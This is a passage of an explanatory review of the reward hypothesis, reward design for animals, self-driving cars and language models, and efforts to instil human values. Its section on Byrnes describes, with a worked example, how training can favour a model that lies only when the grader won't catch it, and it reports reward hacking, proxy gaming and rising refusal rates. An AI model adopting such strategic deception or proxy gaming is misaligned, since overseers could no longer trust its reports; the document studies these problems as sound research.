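| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting the second sock to match the first |

The first four conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that preferences meeting these conditions can be represented by numbers. Suppose someone likes apples best and chocolate least, and we give an apple the value 10 and chocolate the value 0. If they like a guaranteed banana exactly as much as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of an apple and a 60 per cent chance of chocolate, the banana has the value 4. The same method gives every history a number, called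 its utility.

A utility for whole histories is not yet a usable reward. A designer could reward each step with the change in utility it brings, but would then need a complete record of everything that had happened so far. The fifth condition removes this need. If u is utility, t is a step and h is the history that follows it:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. If two histories are worth 10 and 4, adding a step with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 to the start of each makes them worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The gap between them halves from 6 to 3.

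Someone who wants a matching pair of socks prefers a red second sock after a red first one and a blue second sock after a blue one. A reward that depends only on the second sock can't express this preference, and a discount factor doesn't help because it can shrink a preference but not reverse it. The designer can easily fix this by including the colour of the first sock in the description of the present state.

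*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had already reached a related result, that some consistent preferences need a second signal, a multiplier, alongside the reward. It also points out that the hypothesis is trivially true if a goal just means one fixed way of behaving, because the designer can give +1 for every action that matches that behaviour and −1 for every other action. But a designer who can already list the right action for every situation doesn't need an agent that learns.

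Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate conditions like these. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person with consistent goals may still choose badly. This reply helps a designer who can state consistent goals, but it is less useful to anyone who has to infer a person's goals from their choices.

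The theorem sets no limit on how much of life the preferences cover. If a person's preferences over entire lives met all five conditions, one reward function would represent them. The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences meet the conditions, or that a brain computes such a reward.

### Values without a common scale

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but not to have no preference. Adding a small extra to one option helps to tell the two apart. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a coin, but someone who can't decide between two careers may remain just as undecided after one employer adds a hundred pounds to the salary.

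Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may also be comparable only in some respect, and so may a walk on the beach and breakfast. A designer who writes a single reward for all of them has to choose an exchange rate between them, even if the person who values them has none.

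Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon take the objection further in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They argue that evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank against each other because each survives in its own way. They see a living thing's final goal, to persist and reproduce, as a test to pass rather than a quantity to maximise, so they conclude that no single reward can represent it.

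This version is weaker than Chang's. A grasshopper can rank its own options without comparing itself with grass. A test that organisms either pass or fail also satisfies completeness, because every outcome that passes can be equally good. To apply the argument within a single life, Hamidi and Deacon appeal to theories in which patterns of brain activity compete and copy themselves, but they acknowledge they have not shown how such a process would arise.

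### A limit on risk

Their other, more precise objection concerns goals such as gathering food while keeping risk below a set limit. It uses a result from Bowling and colleagues about goals that include a limit on an average.

Suppose a rabbit can feed in an open field, feed by a hedge or stay in its burrow. The field provides 10 units of food, with a 10 per cent chance of meeting a fox. The hedge provides 4 units with a 4 per cent chance, and the burrow provides no food and has no risk. The goal is to get as much food as possible while keeping the average risk at or below 5 per cent. The hedge is then better than the field, because the field's risk is above the limit.

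If the rabbit instead tosses up between going out and staying in its burrow, with an equal chance of each, the hedge plan averages 2 units of food at 2 per cent risk and the field plan averages 5 units at 5 per cent. Both risks are within the limit, so the field plan is now better. Adding the same chance of staying in the burrow to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

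Continuity fails too. The field plan with the coin is better than the hedge, and the hedge is better than going to the field every day. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these plans to be exactly as good as the hedge. But the best plan already takes all the risk the limit allows, so adding any chance of the worst plan breaks the limit and makes the gamble worse than the hedge.

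An engineer might try to replace the limit with a penalty:

reward = food − k × risk

If the choice is between the field and the burrow, going to the field earns 10 − 10k and staying in the burrow earns 0. When k is below 1, the best policy is to go to the field every day, which breaks the limit. When k is above 1, the best policy is to stay in the burrow and starve. When k is exactly 1, every policy is equally good. The goal requires going out on half the days, but no value of k makes that the best policy.

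The example depends on the limit applying to an average. Many bodily limits apply to single events, such as an animal's temperature rising high enough to kill it, and a single reward function can include a very large penalty for that. We might also doubt that a sensible goal would treat 5 per cent risk as acceptable and 5.1 per cent as worse than starving. Someone who would accept slightly more risk for enough extra food has an exchange rate between risk and food, which a single reward can represent. Still, people do set limits of this kind in safety regulations and budgets, and a designer who converts one into a penalty has changed the goal.

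### Many needs in one number

Having several needs does not in itself rule out a single reward, as Hamidi and Deacon concede. A drive function like the one Keramati and Gutkin proposed adds up the distances from many setpoints and returns one reward. If food matters more when an animal is hungry, the designer can make hunger part of the state. An engineer can likewise combine safety, punctuality and economy in one reward for a self-driving taxi, for example by deciding how much lateness to accept for a given saving in energy.

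However, merging the needs can slow learning. For example, an animal might know one path to food and another to water. At full need, the food is worth 10 and the water 8. While the animal is hungry, it gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2, so it learns values of 10 for the food path and 1.6 for the water path. Once it has eaten and become thirsty, the weights change to 0.1 and 1. The paths are now worth 1 and 8, but an agent that stores one value for each path still has the old values. With a learning rate of 0.1, it has to try each path eight times before it values the water path more.

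Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals avoid this by learning a separate value for each type of reward, V₁, V₂ and so on. Each value has its own prediction error, which counts only that type of reward. The animal combines the values only when it needs to choose, using its present needs m₁, m₂ and so on as weights:

V = m₁ V₁ + m₂ V₂ + …

In the example, the animal stores 10 units of food for one path and 8 units of water for the other. When it becomes thirsty, it multiplies these by the new weights and takes the water path at once. Keeping the totals separate loses nothing while the needs stay the same, because weighting each type's total and adding the results gives the same sum as weighting every reward first.

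### Evidence from rats and a monkey

In one experiment, rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that imitate severe salt deprivation, which the animals had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before they had tasted salt in their new condition. An ordinary value learner would still have avoided it. Including salt deprivation in the learner's state wouldn't have helped, because it would have had no experience of deprivation to learn from.

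In another experiment, rats ate as much as they wanted of one of two foods. Their dopamine response to the lever for that food was already lower on the first trial afterwards, before the lever had delivered anything. The Reward Bases model reproduces this result, although Millidge and colleagues fitted its weights to the data.

The model also predicts that dopamine neurons should differ in which rewards they respond to. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey, which had seen pictures that predicted juice or banana. If all the neurons carried the same prediction error, those that responded strongly to the picture for the most juice should also have responded strongly to the picture for the most banana. The correlation was close to zero. The type of reward significantly affected the response in seven neurons, a higher number than in any of 1,000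 analyses with the labels shuffled. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors, and all of them responded to how much the monkey valued the reward. Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary, and 19 neurons from one animal are too few to settle the question.

Other theories can also explain the rats' behaviour. The animals might plan ahead, or they might store how often each place leads to every other place and calculate new values from that. The second method did about as well as Reward Bases in a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of object, but it stored 1,296 numbers instead of 108. Reward Bases is also simpler than planning, which matters because fruit flies adjust their behaviour to hunger and thirst without a cortex.

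Animals don't always revalue rewards instantly, so a formula that reweights everything at once can't fully explain their behavior. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. When the rats were full, they pressed just as often as hungry rats, as long as no food arrived. They stopped only after they had eaten some of the food while full. The result may differ from that of the salt experiment because these rats had to press a lever, whereas the levers in the salt experiment were only signals.

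The basic model learns about every reward, whether or not the animal needs it, but animals that meet a food cue when they are full seem to learn little about it. Millidge and colleagues therefore add a version in which need also scales the prediction error. Yet the rats in the salt experiment had learned about salt when they didn't need it. The researchers suggest that salt is important enough for the brain to track all the time.

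Engineers can also design computer programs that keep several rewards separate, like the agent in the simulated room, so this design is not limited to brains.

### How new ends arise

Food and water are a small part of what people pursue. Rigoli separates ends, which are valuable in themselves, from means, which are useful only for getting something else. He finds good evidence for two kinds of innate end beyond bodily needs, curiosity and social ends. In every culture that researchers have studied, very young children help others and seek closeness and shared attention.

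Learning can add further ends. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats ill, so that it lost its appeal. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. If the cue had been just a means of getting sugar water, they should have lost interest in the cue too. Rigoli argues that people also acquire ends by adopting those of others.

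Juechems and Summerfield suggest how more abstract goals could become rewarding. They extend the homeostatic account of hunger and thirst, in which reward is progress towards a setpoint. They propose that people also learn setpoints for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status, and that progress towards any of these is rewarding in the same way.

This would explain why a hamburger has little value for a hungry vegetarian, and why people work for months to climb a mountain. But it is more a framework than a tested theory. Researchers can easily measure how far blood sugar is from its setpoint, but they have no agreed way to measure how far a person is from moral worth. Without one, almost any choice could count as progress towards some setpoint.

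### Games that people invent

People also set themselves goals that serve no obvious need. Gareth Wild, for example, decided to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe experiments in which children fetched objects efficiently when an adult asked for them, but added their own rules, such as following a pattern on the floor, when asked to do it playfully.

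In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied such goals by asking people to invent a single-player game in a virtual model of a child's bedroom. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program that scores the player's actions. One simple program gives a point each time the player throws a ball into the bin.

The games shared many parts. The researchers found 126 different structures in the programs, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, and three of these were enough to describe throwing a ball into a bin. But 63 structures appeared only once. In one of these, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. People also relied on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks,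 and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

A computer model recombined these parts into new games. Human judges could not tell the ones that resembled people's games from games people had invented. They gave lower ratings to games that were less like anything a person had invented. Some of those combined parts that made sense separately but had no common purpose, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

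The study shows that people can invent a reward function for a new task within minutes, and that a fairly small language can express many such functions. But Davidson and colleagues asked for games with a score, which favours goals that a program can measure. A goal like being a good friend would be much harder to translate into a program. The study also does not show that a player's brain contains anything like these programs.

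### When an arbitrary picture works as a reward

For a goal to guide learning, reaching it has to affect the brain somewhat as a reward does. McDougle and colleagues tested this with abstract pictures that meant nothing to participants until a label marked them as goals. People learned from these pictures, though less well than from points, and brain scans showed similar learning signals in reward regions in both cases.

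In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) asked people to learn which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks of trials, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, each trial began with two abstract pictures, one labelled the goal and the other the non-goal, and a correct answer produced the goal picture.

In the first experiment, 54 participants learned less well with pictures than with points, even when a block used only one pair of pictures. Their performance fell further as the number of pairs rose from one to four, although they had no more trouble recognising the goal picture. Molinaro and Collins suggest that keeping a goal in mind takes up some of the limited working memory that people also need for learning.

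In the second experiment, 51 participants saw pictures of shapes that differed in form, colour and filling. In some blocks, a simple rule picked out all the goals, such as "every filled shape". In others, participants had to consider all three features. They saw each picture equally often in both kinds of block but learned better with the simple rule. This fits the idea that people compress a set of goals into a short reward rule that takes little effort to apply. The researchers do not claim to know how the brain does this.

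People who learn which key to press from a picture don't necessarily want the picture for its own sake. Rigoli makes this point about laboratory tasks in general, where participants may pursue the instructed goal only because they value feeling capable or pleasing the experimenter. These experiments show that people can quickly learn to use almost anything as a learning signal, but not that they come to value it as an end.

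Goals also affect how people respond to ordinary rewards. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people to pick the best option from a set in some trials and the worst in others. In nearly all earlier studies, people were asked to pick the best, so the most rewarding option was also the one that fitted the task. When the researchers separated the two, an option's fit with the current goal explained people's choices and brain activity better than its reward value did. But they also found separate brain signals for expected reward.

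### General agents and general rewards

Language models, like people, can do many kinds of task. One model can repair a program, translate a contract and plan a holiday, even though its developers may have trained it with thousands of graders that each check something limited, such as whether a sorting function works or the solution to an equation is correct.

An agent is general if its policy can handle many activities. It doesn't need a general reward, meaning one that applies the same rule whatever the activity, and an agent with a general reward can still have a policy that handles only a few activities.

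| | Reward for particular tasks | Reward that applies across activities |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with one activity | A chess program | A program that explores a single maze out of curiosity |
| Agent with many activities | A language model trained on many separately graded tasks | An animal driven by hunger, thirst and curiosity |

People belong in both columns of the bottom row because they have broad drives and also invent narrow goals, such as filling every parking space. Some language models also belong in both columns. A reward model that has learned which answers people prefer can score both poems and recipes, though its scores may be less reliable for one than for the other.

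A language model trained with narrow graders can still become general because much of its ability comes from imitating text and what it learns from one task can help with others. Its developers could describe all the graders as one reward function that applies the right test for each task, which would count as a single reward under the reward hypothesis. It would still differ from hunger, because a meal makes the next one less rewarding, whereas a model that passes one coding test normally gets just as much reward for passing the next.

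### Curiosity as a reward

Engineers have also built rewards that aren't tied to any task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews rewards that an agent can calculate entirely from its own observations, so the same formula works in any environment. Harlow's monkeys seem to have had a similar kind of reward, and so do bumblebees, which roll small balls around without getting anything for it.

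One such reward, empowerment, measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the agent has chosen an action from the uncertainty before the choice:

empowerment = the highest possible value of [uncertainty about the next state − uncertainty about the next state once the action is known]

For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. In the open, its four actions lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the actions leave it in place, so there are only three possible outcomes and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In a dead end it is 1 bit. An agent with this reward therefore prefers open spaces even when it has no specific use for them. But it may also settle in a small area with plenty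 of options and never explore the rest of the world.

An agent can instead receive a curiosity reward for observations it failed to predict. This encourages exploration, but a screen of random static is never predictable, so the agent may watch it indefinitely. Rewarding learning progress, meaning a drop in prediction error, avoids this particular problem. If the agent's error in a new room falls from 10 to 8, it receives a reward of 2. In front of the static, the error stays at 10, so the agent receives no reward.

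Juechems and Summerfield noted in 2019 that engineers mostly used signals such as curiosity rewards to supplement an ordinary task reward. Hamidi and Deacon add that someone still has to choose the formula, so a curiosity reward replaces one human-designed objective with another, even when it isn't tied to a particular task.

Belikov hopes that combining several of these rewards will make up for their separate weaknesses. He also proposes an experiment in which agents have limited energy, so an agent that stays in one interesting spot eventually runs out and has to look elsewhere.

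## Why human values are hard to state as a reward

Engineers have found it hard to write a reward for driving, even though most adults can tell good driving from bad and driving is only a small part of life. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars with reinforcement learning. They examined ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly by corresponding with the people who wrote them.

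### Ten rewards for driving

One check by Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would rather the car stayed parked. The team could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. This can happen if the car earns reward for every metre of progress and the penalty for crashing is smaller than the reward it has earned by then.

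Another check measures how much risk a reward function accepts. Suppose it gives +10 for a completed trip, −90 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If the chance of a crash is p, the average reward for setting out is:

10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p

Suppose an engineer gives a driving agent a reward of 10 for a trip without a crash, a penalty of 90 for a crash, and 0 for staying parked. An agent that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0 per trip, so it is indifferent between driving and staying parked. One that crashes on one trip in eleven should drive. To keep the car parked unless it crashes less than once in a million trips, the engineer would need a penalty of almost 10 million.

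Knox and colleagues found this break-even point for each of the nine reward functions and converted it into kilometres per collision. They compared the results with estimates for American drivers, including a rough one for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. None of the nine required the car to drive as safely as a drunk teenager. Even the most cautious one would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

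One reason to keep the crash penalty small is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive a little, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function also favoured driving habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe this as a general problem: the rewards people write often mix ends with means, so the agent pursues a means even when it doesn't help.

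Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This catches obvious failures, like a car that drives in circles, but it tests the car's driving more than the reward function. A team can end up with a car that rarely crashes in its tests and a reward function that still ranks a crash above staying parked.

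### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

A designer can also write the wrong reward from the start. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) divided such mistakes into three kinds. To study them, they built nine flawed proxy rewards for simulated traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the video game Riverraid. They paired each with a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. They then trained agents on the proxy reward, scored them on the true one, and repeated this with larger and larger neural networks.

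| Kind of error | Example | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The designer cares about travel time and carbon emissions but gives emissions too little weight | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | The city measures speed only on highways, so congestion moves to local streets | 1 of 1 |

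An agent rewarded for average speed, a seemingly reasonable substitute for journey time, can increase its reward by keeping one car from ever arriving. Suppose nine cars are on a highway and the agent controls a tenth that is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine travel at 30, and the average over all ten is 27. In a simulation of this problem, agents with small networks merged, while agents with larger networks learned to stop.

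In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. The researchers invented all nine proxies, so we can't infer from the proportions how common each mistake is in practice. The other four proxies weren't necessarily safe either. When the researchers trained agents for longer on a Riverraid reward with the wrong weights, the true reward rose and then fell.

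The epidemic case most closely resembles the difficulty of stating human values as a reward. The proxy reward counted public health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions early, before hospitals filled up, and so kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This did very well on the proxy reward, but people may not accept strict rules when they see little sign of disease, and the reward gave the agents no incentive to take this into account.

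### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers forget things, so an agent might do better if it didn't take its reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant. People do something similar in conversation. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

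In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well on test maps with only dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava, which she never thought about.

The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like on the maps she had in mind. In symbols:

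probability that she writes r, if she means r* ∝ e^(β × V)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". V is how well a robot that follows r would do on the test maps, as measured by r*. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is, and at 0 the robot learns nothing from her written reward. The robot then infers from the reward she wrote which rewards she might have meant.

Suppose the robot considers three possibilities: crossing lava is worth +100, 0 or −100 to Alice. Her test maps had no lava, so all three would have produced the same behaviour there. What she wrote therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer any of them, and if it started with a probability of one third for each, it keeps them. It now has to choose between a shortcut through the lava and a detour:

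| | Lava worth +100 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −100 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 108 | 8 | −92 | 8 | −92 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that maximises average reward still walks into the lava, because that path averages 8 and the detour averages 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot cautious, so that it chooses the path with the best worst case, which is the detour.

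In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the map, these robots entered it much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method helped even when the robot had no "lava" category and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known terrain types, because the classifier was quite likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

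The cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would walk around even a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. The method also fails if none of the rewards the robot considers is close to the true one. And it relies on the designer getting the reward roughly right for the situations she did think about, which more than half of the participants in Booth's study failed to do for one layout of a tiny grid.

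### Lying and getting caught lying

Designers can try to make up for an imperfect reward by penalising each failure as it appears, but Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that this won't work for dishonesty. He calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the outside world. Game scores are behaviourist, and so is a reward model that reads only a language model's answers. Such a reward can't penalise lying itself, only the lies that the grader detects.

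Suppose a model does 100 tasks and can gain 1 point on each by lying. The grader catches lies on 60 of the tasks and takes away 10 points for each lie it catches.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 |
| Always lie | 100 − 600 = −500 |
| Lie only when the grader won't notice | 40 |

Training that increases reward favours the third policy, which lies only when the grader won't catch it. A larger penalty for lying doesn't help, because this policy never incurs it. Better detection helps, but this policy still earns the most reward as long as the grader misses some lies.

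This depends on the model being able to tell which lies the grader will miss. If it can't, each lie gains 1 point but loses an average of 6, so honesty scores higher. Developers could therefore set traps, fake opportunities to misbehave that the model can't distinguish from real ones. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would teach a model to dislike breaking rules. He compares the model to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the gate open and a bus outside is about to leave the country, the prisoner will escape, because punishment taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him from wanting to get out.

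Game-playing programs can already learn rules with exceptions. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. A model might therefore learn "don't lie unless you can get away with it", even though "don't lie" is a simpler rule.

Byrnes accepts that his argument is not conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward. The argument is mainly about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, which would learn much as a brain does. He thinks training on human preferences has been fairly harmless in language models because it adds little ability and developers limit how far it can change the model. He is more worried about training on verifiable rewards, which has already produced models that lie and cheat. He thinks more of it would gradually dilute the good behaviour that models picked up from human text.

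### Rewards triggered by thoughts

Parents and teachers also miss many of the lies that children tell, yet most people grow up with some dislike of lying. Byrnes attributes this to rewards that respond to thoughts as well as to outward events. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he gives the example of someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. The realisation is rewarding, although nothing outside the person's head has changed.

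For a reward to work like this, innate circuits have to respond to the feelings of other people, which they can't observe. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a way round this:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to signs of another person, such as a face or a voice.
2. The Thought Assessors, which connect learned concepts to innate reactions, pick up which thoughts go with these signs. Eventually, just thinking of a friend can set off the same response.
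3. The response briefly turns attention away from the person's own body. A feeling that the brain represents in that fraction of a second is therefore probably the friend's, and the innate circuits treat it as such.
4. The circuits turn that feeling into a reward.

In simplified form, the last step is:

reward = importance × attitude × the other person's apparent pleasure

Attitude is positive towards friends and negative towards enemies. Importance reflects how much seems to be at stake with the other person. Suppose a neighbour and a boss both seem pleased, at a level of 2, and the attitude to both is +1. If the neighbour's importance is 1 and the boss's is 3, multiplying the three numbers gives rewards of 2 and 6. With an attitude of −1, the same formula makes an enemy's pleasure unpleasant and an enemy's pain enjoyable, so Byrnes derives both compassion and spite from a single circuit.

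Byrnes also derives the wish for approval from this circuit. It is especially active when someone makes eye contact or calls for our attention, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about us. We therefore come to want them to feel pleased about us in particular. Later we can get a weaker version of the same reward by imagining how we look to people we admire, which he identifies with pride. Someone who tells an undetectable lie may lose some of this reward immediately, because they can imagine what a friend would think of it.

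Byrnes tests the idea against a thought experiment. A supernatural being offers to give his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. An agent with a behaviourist reward would learn to accept offers like this, since they bring a benefit and no penalty. Byrnes would refuse, and he thinks this is because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. He also supposes that the brain updates its learned detector of other people only when someone is physically present. The detector still responds to thoughts of absent people, but it doesn't learn from their absence that harming them brings no penalty.

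Scientists have tested very little of this. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the Thought Assessors, but he calls his social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he can only guess where the relevant neurons are. Rats free trapped companions they are friendly with, but they may do this because they find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which wouldn't require any sense of what the other rat feels. The theory suggests that people who are hard to excite, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, but Byrnes says he hasn't checked whether they do.

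Even if the theory is right, engineers who wanted to copy the circuit would first have to find the pattern that represents a person inside a network that formed its own concepts. Byrnes warns that if they misidentified it, the AI might feel compassion for other AIs but not for people. A faithful copy would also include the spite. A reward that responds to something internal can still be unsafe. Curiosity rewards are of this kind, and Byrnes thinks they make an AI's motives harder to control.

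### Drawing values out of a language model

The difficulties described so far are worst for an agent that learns about people only through its reward. Language models first learn from advice columns, novels, court judgments and arguments about right and wrong, and they can usually explain why a lie was cruel or a promise mattered. Perhaps developers only need to draw out what a model has already learned about human values, without having to state them.

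Marks and colleagues proposed one version of this idea, the persona selection model, in 2026. According to this model, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Rewarding honesty in one kind of conversation could then strengthen an honest character, which would also be honest in other kinds.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in this way. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, avoiding unnecessary risk and staying open to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 areas of life, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a student has lost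 the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes. A model without the training offered typical values labelled as illustrative, while the trained model told the student not to invent numbers and to hand in an honest, incomplete report.

The researchers then trained two models with the same amount of computation. One received ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5 per cent of those tasks with the new conversations and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

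Surprisingly, the training also helped with situations unlike those in the new conversations. The researchers tested this by training another model whose special conversations were all about health, and it did better on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On a test with coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement, but it was still far from reliable.

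Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, whereas rewarding beneficial behaviour significantly improved results on seven of them. The improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the subject matter of the conversations.

The trained model also became more cautious. It refused 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ordinary model, and 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent. But refusals don't explain most of the gains. When the researchers compared only answers to questions that both models had answered, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests.

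These results are good evidence that a language model connects honesty about medicine with honesty about code, so developers don't have to write a rule for every case. They are less informative about how the model would behave if it were sure nobody was checking, because a model might do well partly by recognising tests. To reduce this possibility, the researchers included 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. OpenAI also built many of the 53 tests itself, and all the tests measure what models write, which is evidence that Byrnes considers insufficient.

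### Written principles

OpenAI uses a similar understanding of values in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The October 2026 version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it drops much of the detailed guidance on style. It also adds advice on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want.

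The most basic requirement is that the model treat an instruction as a guide to what someone wants rather than carry it out to the letter. This approach resembles inverse reward design. For example, if a user asks for a shorter report, the model shouldn't delete the warning that the figures are provisional.

Broad principles leave a lot to interpretation. "Care" and "human agency" can conflict when an adult asks for help with a risky diet, and neither principle specifies how much risk is too much. Examples could settle such cases, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult situations. He still considers the spec solid overall.

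The Spec also only describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, and the company still has to train its models to behave that way. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, notes that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec. The company is looking for training methods that would make the principles part of how its models behave.

### Knowing values and being moved by them

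That gap between a principle and a model's behaviour is the main weakness in the idea that models already have our values. A successful con artist understands honesty, trust and guilt very well, and uses that understanding to choose victims. Similarly, a language model trained on millions of novels can write convincingly as a kind doctor or as a swindler. It can use its knowledge of values equally well for either character, so something else has to determine which one it plays.

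In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. A model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning became worse at medicine, as expected, but its score on general questions about alignment also fell by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training probably shifted the model toward other behaviours it had already learned about, rather than erasing what it had learned about honesty or kindness.

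A model trained on beneficial traits lost only 0.07 on the same questions. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make good behaviour harder to remove, but the researchers point out that ordinary reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect. In a better-controlled test, they told models to play a medical adviser who gives careless, misleading answers. The average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14 for the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and from 0.46 to 0.34 for the model with the beneficial training. Both models still responded equally well to instructions to be more careful.

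So training can teach a model to describe good behaviour and also change how readily the model abandons it. It is harder to say whether such a model is moved by values. Byrnes's careful liar would pass most of the same tests, because it behaves well whenever it expects someone to notice. To tell this liar from a model that is moved by values, researchers would need to test a capable model when it is convinced that it can gain something by misbehaving and that nobody will find out.

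### Whose values count

Even if an engineer could get a machine to adopt any values perfectly, someone would still have to choose them. According to Knox and colleagues, a self-driving car affects the interests of many people, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents. The relative weight of their interests may vary by place, as may driving customs. The researchers found no established method for measuring how well a reward function serves such a range of people.

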